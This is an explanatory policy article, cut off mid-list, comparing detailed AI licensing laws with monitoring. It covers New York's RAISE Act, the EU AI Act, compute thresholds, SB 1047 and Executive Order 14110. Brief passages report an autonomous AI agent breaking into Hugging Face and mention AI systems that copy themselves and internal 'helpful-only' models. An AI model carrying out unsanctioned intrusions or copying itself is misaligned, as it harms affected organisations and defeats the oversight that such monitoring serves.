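# Detailed policy plans versus monitoring for fast-changing frontier AI

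## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A legislature that wants to govern it this year can choose between two bills. One creates a full licensing scheme, in which nobody may run a powerful system without the state's permission. The other only requires developers to report what they are doing, and leaves them free to build and release what they like. People who work on AI policy disagree about which should come first, and the question is hard because frontier models can change faster than a legislature can pass a law.

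New York's legislature had both kinds of bill before it in its 2025–2026 session. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) would require a license to operate a "high-risk" AI system in the state. The secretary of state could refuse a license because of the applicant's character, revoke it for missed reports, and suspend it for up to thirty days without a hearing if there is a substantial risk of public harm. The bill covers much more than frontier models, including software that stores patient records or profiles people for targeted advertising. Legilist's *A 3356*, a bill tracker page, shows the bill in committee, with its latest action on January 7, 2026.

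Governor Kathy Hochul signed the reporting bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and a heavily amended version the following March. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, developers will have to publish a report on each new frontier model from January 1, 2027, and tell a new state office about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers must also publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks. They have to register by filing a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but the summary doesn't mention any power for the office to refuse a release.

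Licensing has also had support inside the industry. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A country can also drift toward licensing without its legislature choosing it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request, until the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*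 (2026) and calls the result voluntary in name only. That label is contested, but the episode shows that a government may do more than monitor AI even when the legislature has passed only a reporting law or no law at all.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

A government can watch or restrict different things at different stages of a model's development and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The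 number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, is the model's training compute. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The RAISE Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example by training it further on specialist material or by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. They typically alternate between this work and testing until the model does what they want. Some tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping to make a weapon. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and a filter for harmful requests, to form a system. A rule written for models like GPT-5 may not cover systems like ChatGPT, and vice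 versa.

A developer's staff may already be using a model before the public sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organization that developed it. The internal model can differ considerably from the public product. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system read private code, run programs on company servers or launch new training runs. Much of this work is AI research, so an internal model can help build its successor.

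Internal use is also what outsiders see least. When a company sells a product, customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose these models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safety measures in place, and who is responsible for decisions.

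At release, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or it can let anyone download the weights, after which nobody can recall them. In either case, developers keep updating systems after release in response to what users do. Running the model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and newer "reasoning" models use more of it to work through a problem in steps before answering.

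| Stage | What a government could observe | What a law could control |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The chips and computing power that a developer uses | Access to chips; duties above a compute threshold |
| Post-training and testing | Results of capability evaluations | Which tests a developer must run, and who runs them |
| Internal deployment | Uses, permissions and safeguards, mostly through the developer's own reports | Conditions on what staff may do with an untested model |
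| Release | The product itself, and outsiders' tests of it | Permission to launch; delay; a ban on releasing the weights |
| After release | Incidents, patterns of use, updates | Deadlines for incident reports; withdrawal of models that the developer still hosts |

### Publishing, reporting and binding rules

Laws on frontier AI impose different kinds of duty. A transparency requirement is a duty to publish information. A reporting requirement is a duty to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. A binding rule constrains development or release itself, for example by forbidding a launch or making it conditional on a safety test.

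The amended RAISE Act requires both public and confidential disclosure. Developers must publish reports on new models on their websites. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send confidential summaries to New York's Department of Financial Services, normally every three months. The version that Hochul first signed went further and set a binding rule on deployment. The National Law Review reported that it prohibited deploying a frontier model where this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". DWT lists no equivalent among the duties in the amended act.

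In practice, the line between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes under the RAISE Act, so a company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model has arguably bound itself. But the company chose what to promise, and it can change the promise as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would give developers less discretion. It would set minimum requirements for their frameworks and require an independent compliance audit every year, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

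### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry about acting at the wrong time is much older than frontier AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

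According to a law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, many of a technology's effects appear only when people use it at scale and rearrange their work and habits around it. By then, companies and customers have a stake in keeping it as it is, and they resist change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a closely related "evidence dilemma" for AI. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

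The dilemma is real, but it does not make control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives civil aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Both involve complex systems whose failures are hard to predict, yet both have strong safety records, partly because engineers built in several layers of protection and partly because a limited number of competent organizations run the facilities. Frontier AI is similar in that only a few companies develop the leading models. But the article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and that phrase fairly describes a model that can write software, give biological advice and run a business process.

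Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one of them, and prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes and are cheap to alter. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce this advice to monitoring and a continual search for errors. A government that monitors carefully but cannot change course has followed only part of it.

A separate difficulty, known as the pacing problem, is that law moves more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term this way in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The writer Larry Downes had made the same point in 2009, saying that technology changes exponentially and law incrementally; he is quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological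 Determinism* (2018). In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant writes that, as a result, some problems fall under increasingly obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

People often cite the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma together, but the two need different solutions. A legislature that could pass a bill in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the bill. A legislature with perfect foresight that took three years to pass a bill would benefit more from faster procedures than from better information.

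### Three claims that people run together

Both problems come up constantly in arguments against detailed AI laws. Those arguments tend to slide between three claims:

- Detailed plans date quickly. A detailed plan is a law or proposal that fixes in advance who must do what, at which thresholds and in which order.
- Monitoring should come first. Monitoring means measuring the same things repeatedly, so that people notice changes.
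- Monitoring is enough for now.

The disagreement involves three claims that need different evidence. The claim that detailed plans date quickly can be tested by looking at how past laws and proposals aged. The claim that monitoring should come first depends on whether governments write better rules when they have better information, and it leaves open how long they should gather information before acting. The claim that monitoring is enough for now is a bet that nothing terrible will happen before the government has both the evidence and the powers to respond.

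Someone can consistently think that detailed plans date quickly and that monitoring is not enough, as the policy writer Anton Leicht does. Leicht wrote the essay *A Moving Target* just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. It argues that lawmakers have repeatedly aimed at the technical approach of the day, only to see developers move on, and that nobody yet knows enough to pass comprehensive regulation. Leicht supports transparency duties and outside evaluations but thinks the stakes go well beyond anything they could settle. This position is uncomfortable because it rejects the ambitious laws on offer without accepting the modest ones as an answer.

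The policy researcher Helen Toner (2024) also says in *How to Govern AI* that even experts do not understand how these models work on the inside, which makes the next capabilities hard to predict. She concludes that governments have to find some way forward despite this uncertainty, because AI is already in wide use.

Someone who expects detailed plans to become outdated quickly therefore has several options. One is an if-then rule, which a legislature adopts now but takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Another is a broad duty that a regulator can reinterpret as models change. The belief that monitoring is enough also doesn't depend on how quickly laws become outdated. A person could expect a detailed law to last for decades and still oppose it because they think the risks are too small to justify the cost.

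### The main positions

The main positions range roughly from the least government compulsion to the most. Near the low end, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, prefers decentralized governance and "soft law" (norms and guidance without legal force) to traditional regulation. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, want governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. *Radical Optionality* calls for information, staff and legal powers to be in place in advance, so that many policy responses stay available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants binding rules now, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. At the high end, *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a full international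 plan.

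## How quickly do detailed AI rules go out of date?

Some rules for frontier AI are now old enough to assess. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047, and President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 all used a compute threshold, and none has turned out as its drafters planned. They went wrong for different reasons, although people often cite them together as proof that detailed rules go out of date quickly.

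A rule on AI can fail in at least four ways:

- **A drifting threshold.** The number in the rule stays the same while the technology changes what it stands for.
- **The wrong object.** The rule covers models, for example, when the danger comes from systems built on them or from the conduct of the company.
- **A wrong technical assumption.** The rule depends on a belief about how the technology works, and the belief stops being true.
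- **Lost political support.** The rule may still fit the technology, but the people in power no longer want it.

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock trace most of the technical failures to one cause. Lawmakers can rarely write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that officials can measure. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve its purpose. The rule may be overinclusive and cover harmless conduct, underinclusive and miss harmful conduct, or both. Some error is tolerable. People can drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50, but the speed limit is still more useful than an order to "drive safely" because drivers and police know what it means.

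### Tape recorders and supercomputers

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was written around the wrong technology. American record companies and makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed the copying and added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected the digital audio tape recorder to become a standard household device and wrote detailed definitions on that basis. The definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

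The tape recorder never caught on, and people started keeping music on their computers. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, but a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio because it copied files only from a hard drive. The court noted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* puts the law's useful life at less than six years. The law went out of date mainly because it excluded computers. Winter and Bullock think that without this exclusion, the royalty scheme might have covered the Rio and later the iPod, so a law nearly as detailed could have lasted much longer.

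The same article describes a case closer to AI. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed that limit, and the Clinton administration raised it six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million, or 436 times the 1991 limit. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit had accounted for faster machines, but it could not account for clusters because the rule measured one machine at a time. The government still kept the metric until 2006.

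### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, with heavy duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. That works for a product with one purpose but works badly for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't know everything customers will do with it. Lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose models late in the process, and the Act became law in June 2024.

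These provisions impose extra duties for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models that don't meet this threshold. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumed" suggests, because the rest of the definition is so vague. For example, it is unclear whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would count as general-purpose models.

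Caputo also notes that the provisions apply to "models". This was a reasonable choice when lawmakers drafted them, but systems and agents built on models may now be a larger source of risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, came out in July 2025 and was partly an attempt to close this gap.

Leicht cites the Act as one example of lawmakers failing to keep up with changes in AI. Its drafters focused on deployed systems just before general-purpose models became dominant, and then on pre-training compute just before developers turned to inference. They did fall behind both times, but they corrected the first mistake before the law passed, so that mistake did not make the law outdated.

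The first substantive amendment came two years after adoption. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, and lawmakers adopted the final version on July 8, 2026. It took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed them by sixteen months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities that would oversee compliance were ready on time. None of the four kinds of failure fits this delay well, because the high-risk rules themselves had not gone out of date.

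Other changes in the Omnibus do look like corrections to rules that covered too much or too little. The original definition of a "safety component" risked treating some harmless software as high-risk, so lawmakers narrowed it. The list of banned practices did not explicitly cover "nudification" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people, so lawmakers added them, citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption.

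*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses what was left unchanged, above all the duties on general-purpose models. The dates below come from that article, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

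| Part of the Act | Timetable as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Labels for deepfakes and notices that a user is dealing with AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | In force since August 2, 2026; systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 |
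| Ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027, moved from August 2, 2026 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2028, moved from August 2, 2027 |

Legal 500 notes that the new dates for high-risk systems are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

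The general-purpose provisions were not delayed, but more than five years still passed between the Commission's proposal and its first power to fine a model developer. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, just before that power took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. Soares describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

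### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A compute threshold drifts because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. They improve their algorithms, and they train on better data. Suppose a certain capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

If r is 3 and the capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it will take 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two years. After four years it will take 10²⁶ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would by then miss models that are as capable as the ones it once covered but were trained with only about an eightieth of the computing power.

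Older estimates of r are close to 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute required halves every two months.

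The best current figure for this purpose probably comes from Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho adds that the guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". Here is what that range does to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

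| Yearly reduction | Needed after two years | Needed after four years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 4 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

The four-year figure in the bottom row is hard to believe, because a single modern AI chip can perform that many operations in about half a day. The figure mostly shows how an error in the rate compounds, which makes long extrapolations from these numbers unreliable. But even at the low end, a fixed threshold loses three-quarters of its reach in two years.

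There are good reasons to doubt the headline rate. Ho notes that the studies rely on few data points, because developers often keep their training compute secret, and that most of the studies treat all laboratories as equally skilled. One critic calculated that without this assumption, progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho's earlier paper found. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work.

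A further doubt, more important for lawmakers, is whether small developers benefit as much from new methods as large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale. Ho cites its comparison of a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at the frontier, dangerous capabilities will reach small developers more slowly than the table implies. The paper's experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ operations, however, so applying their results to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

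Better data may help small developers more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that as computing requirements fall, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous training runs would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough for such a run, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible.

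### When too many models cross the line

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, companies well behind the leaders eventually train models that exceed it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer whose training runs are a tenth the size of the leader's would reach the leader's present scale in about twenty months.

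This has already happened to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold was just below the best-known model of 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models at or above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. The 33 included Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which few people would count among the world's most dangerous models. Where developers kept their figures secret, Epoch had to infer compute from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

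*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of additional models would probably exceed the AI Act's regulatory threshold within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

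The Commission's hesitation is easier to understand given that the threshold's two possible purposes require opposite changes. The Commission would have to raise the threshold about fourfold a year to keep it at the level of the most advanced models, but lower it tenfold a year, on Ho's estimate, to keep it at a fixed level of danger. After two years, the two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,700. A regulator has to decide what the threshold is for before updating it, and the term "systemic risk" allows either purpose.

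### Reasoning models and inference compute

Reasoning models cause a different problem from numerical threshold drift, because they weaken the assumption that training compute is a good measure of capability. Lawmakers adopted this measure when developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training bigger. Caputo explains that regulators liked it partly because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see who was preparing one. The other reason Caputo gives is that "scaling laws" roughly predicted how good the resulting model would be.

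A reasoning model gets part of its ability from inference compute. Two copies of the same model have identical training compute, so a training threshold treats them the same even if one thinks for a hundred times as long and solves much harder problems. Post-training is less of a loophole because a law can count it, as California's current frontier law, SB 53, does with fine-tuning. Counting inference as well would stretch the word "training" quite far, as Caputo says of the EU's text.

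Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes evidence that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that estimate and the comparison with GPT-5 are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, while the EU's lower threshold may still have caught it.

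This dip in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 had, and a company with more chips has good reason to scale up training and inference together. Training compute probably still distinguishes a frontier developer from a university laboratory. It is much less useful for ranking the top models or predicting what one of them will be able to do after another six months of post-training.

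### SB 1047 and the DeepSeek argument

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Until 2027, its main test for a "covered model" would have been whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

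*SB 1047 is weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an amendment that added the dollar test to the compute test, so that a model had to meet both to be covered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied, and that allowance would grow as computing got cheaper. This would shrink the bill's coverage, as would more efficient training.

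The bill allowed for some change. It required a state agency to issue new rules on the compute figure by January 1, 2027, with approval from a nine-member board, Inside Global Tech reported. But only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) later described updating as "notably absent" from the final draft. This criticism seems too harsh about the compute figure, but it is fair about the dollar figure, which was the one likely to matter.

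Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which became the favorite example of critics of thresholds. They said it was a strong model that the strictest proposed American law would not have covered. The final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $5.6 million, around one-eighteenth of SB 1047's threshold. V3 also isn't on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it probably fell below the EU's threshold too.

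DeepSeek's headline cost left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, as people often point out. Those omissions matter for judging DeepSeek's finances, but they are not a defense of SB 1047, because the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used in training.

Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reply in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025). He called V3 "not a unique breakthrough" and placed it on the expected path of falling costs. He was arguing for export controls and had an interest in playing down a Chinese rival, but his claim fits the efficiency estimates above. It also supports the critics' main point, because if cheap models like V3 were predictable, so was the drift of the threshold.

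DeepSeek V3 shows that a given capability gets cheap quickly, but not that SB 1047 would have missed the most dangerous models. Epoch lists no model above 10²⁶ operations from before 2025, so the bill's drafters were evidently aiming at the next generation and not at models like GPT-4. V3 was outside that target because it was a cheap model that roughly matched the existing frontier.

GPT-5 is better evidence against the bill. Epoch's list has only two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The list stops in mid-2025, but up to then it supports Leicht's claim that the technical frontier would have been hard to classify under SB 1047. A law that covered Grok-3 and missed GPT-5 would have been hard to defend, even though GPT-5 was neither cheap nor from an unknown company.

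### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order contained what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the first living example of a compute threshold. Developers had to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered large computing clusters, and it required the Commerce Department to replace these provisional definitions with better ones. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

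President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ on Epoch AI's list, came out in February 2025, though the duty had also applied to models still in training.

This was a reporting requirement, roughly what supporters of monitoring recommend, and the order included a way to update its threshold. It was still cancelled because the next president did not support it. A government that chooses monitoring because detailed rules are fragile should expect its monitoring to be fragile too, particularly if it rests on an executive order, which a president can cancel alone. A statute is harder to undo. The EU needed more than seven months to turn the Omnibus proposal into law, even with broad political agreement.

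### Provisions that lasted

Some provisions have held up. The 10²⁶ compute threshold outlasted both the executive order and SB 1047. It appears in New York's RAISE Act and, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, in California's 2025 law, which also uses a separate test of $500 million in annual revenue to identify the large developers with extra duties. The revenue test is useful because it applies to the company, not the model. It would still cover OpenAI if OpenAI trained its next model for a tenth of the price. The general definition of a frontier model still depends on compute, though, so a future GPT-5 could fall below the threshold.

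A number's survival is weak evidence that it works, because legislators copy figures from one another. The 10²⁶ threshold may have lasted partly because everyone in the debate already knew it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested after the veto, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number.

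Broadly worded parts of the EU Act have aged better than its threshold. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities, among its systemic risks. Lawmakers wrote that before any model was very good at it. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of these capabilities, and the Act's wording fit the case without amendment. The example doesn't show that the Act changed anyone's behavior, since Anthropic may well have done the same without it.

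The most durable rule that Winter and Bullock discuss uses no proxy. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, declares contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal, and courts have applied those words since 1890 to industries that its drafters could not have imagined. But the broad wording left companies uncertain about what was illegal until decades of court decisions clarified it. Frontier AI developers may change their methods several times before the first case under a similarly broad rule reaches an appeals court.

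This evidence comes from very few cases. SB 1047 never took effect, the executive order barely did, and the EU could not fine a model developer until August 2026. The older examples come from an article about how rules fail, whose authors chose them to show how misspecification happens, so they are not evidence of how often it happens. Nobody has counted the technology laws that have not gone out of date.

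The compute numbers went out of date within one to three years on most estimates, and the focus on pre-training didn't last much longer, but technical change did not by itself end any of the three measures. A new president revoked the executive order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly on the ground that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The EU's longest delay came from missing standards and unprepared authorities, and a more accurate forecast of AI would not have prevented it, though a simpler law might have.

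## Why might monitoring come before detailed rules?

If lawmakers keep misjudging where AI is heading, one response is to learn more before writing detailed rules. The argument has four premises. Nobody knows what form AI will take. Better information would reduce that uncertainty. A bad rule is hard to undo once it is law. And governments need years to build the staff and procedures to regulate well, so they can't wait until a danger is obvious to prepare. If all four are right, governments should gather information and build capacity now, and leave most of the detailed rules until later.

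### Uncertainty about what comes next

In a 2024 TED talk, Toner said part of the difficulty is that AI researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, whereas everyone knew what it meant to fly before the Wright brothers built a plane. As a result, researchers have very different expectations about where the technology is going and how fast. They used to distinguish narrow AI, trained for one task, from general AI that could do everything a person can, but ChatGPT fit neither description. Looking inside a model doesn't help much either, because it can contain trillions of numbers and researchers have few good ways to work out what each one does.

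People can discover new capabilities in a model even after its release. Long after OpenAI launched GPT-4, someone found that it could play chess, but only if the user prompted it in a specific way.

The fight over SB 1047 showed how this uncertainty becomes a political conflict. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought an early draft would essentially kill open-source AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two equally famous researchers, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Financial interests explain some of the split, but so do different expectations about the future. People who doubt that AI will become very dangerous in the next few years see mostly drawbacks in such a bill, while people who expect catastrophic misuse see a modest precaution. Measuring what models can do might narrow that gap where further argument could not.

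### What better information could do

Whittlestone and Clark made an early case for monitoring in 2021. They pointed out that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments, even though researchers had been developing the underlying technology for more than a decade. A government that followed published benchmarks could have anticipated these products and examined their biases before companies sold them widely.

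Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition testing. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The US standards agency, NIST, then tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing instead of occasional audits like these, because companies keep updating their products and one that passes a test today may fail after the next update. They expected this to speed up regulation and to create gentler alternatives, such as public rankings of the fairest systems.

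Governments can also look for early signs of danger outside the AI companies. For example, hospitals could screen patients with unusual illnesses for an artificial virus, and cloud providers could watch for AI systems that copy themselves.

Whittlestone and Clark warned that the most likely way for their plan to fail was for a government to set up a measurement body that had no connection to the officials who make decisions and produced data they couldn't use. They recommended starting with small pilot projects that meet a clear need in a particular department. The warning applies at least as much to frontier AI, where an office might know exactly how well every model does on a test of dangerous biology but have no contact with anyone who can act on the result.

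Information also can't settle every policy question. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) treats it as common sense that agencies decide better when they know more, and that is surely right for most decisions. But a test of today's model is only a rough guide to next year's model, and no test can determine how much risk a society should accept.

### From public data to company secrets

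Whittlestone and Clark asked very little of companies in their 2021 proposal. In a footnote, they said that governments would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect to get. The one exception was security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

Later proposals asked for much more. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047. After the veto they wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) together. They warned that the leading companies now rarely published their most advanced research, and that someone could build a system of world-changing capability more or less in secret. They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

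- **Capabilities in development.** When a developer first observes a major new capability, the public should hear about it. The developer would not have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** Developers should publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
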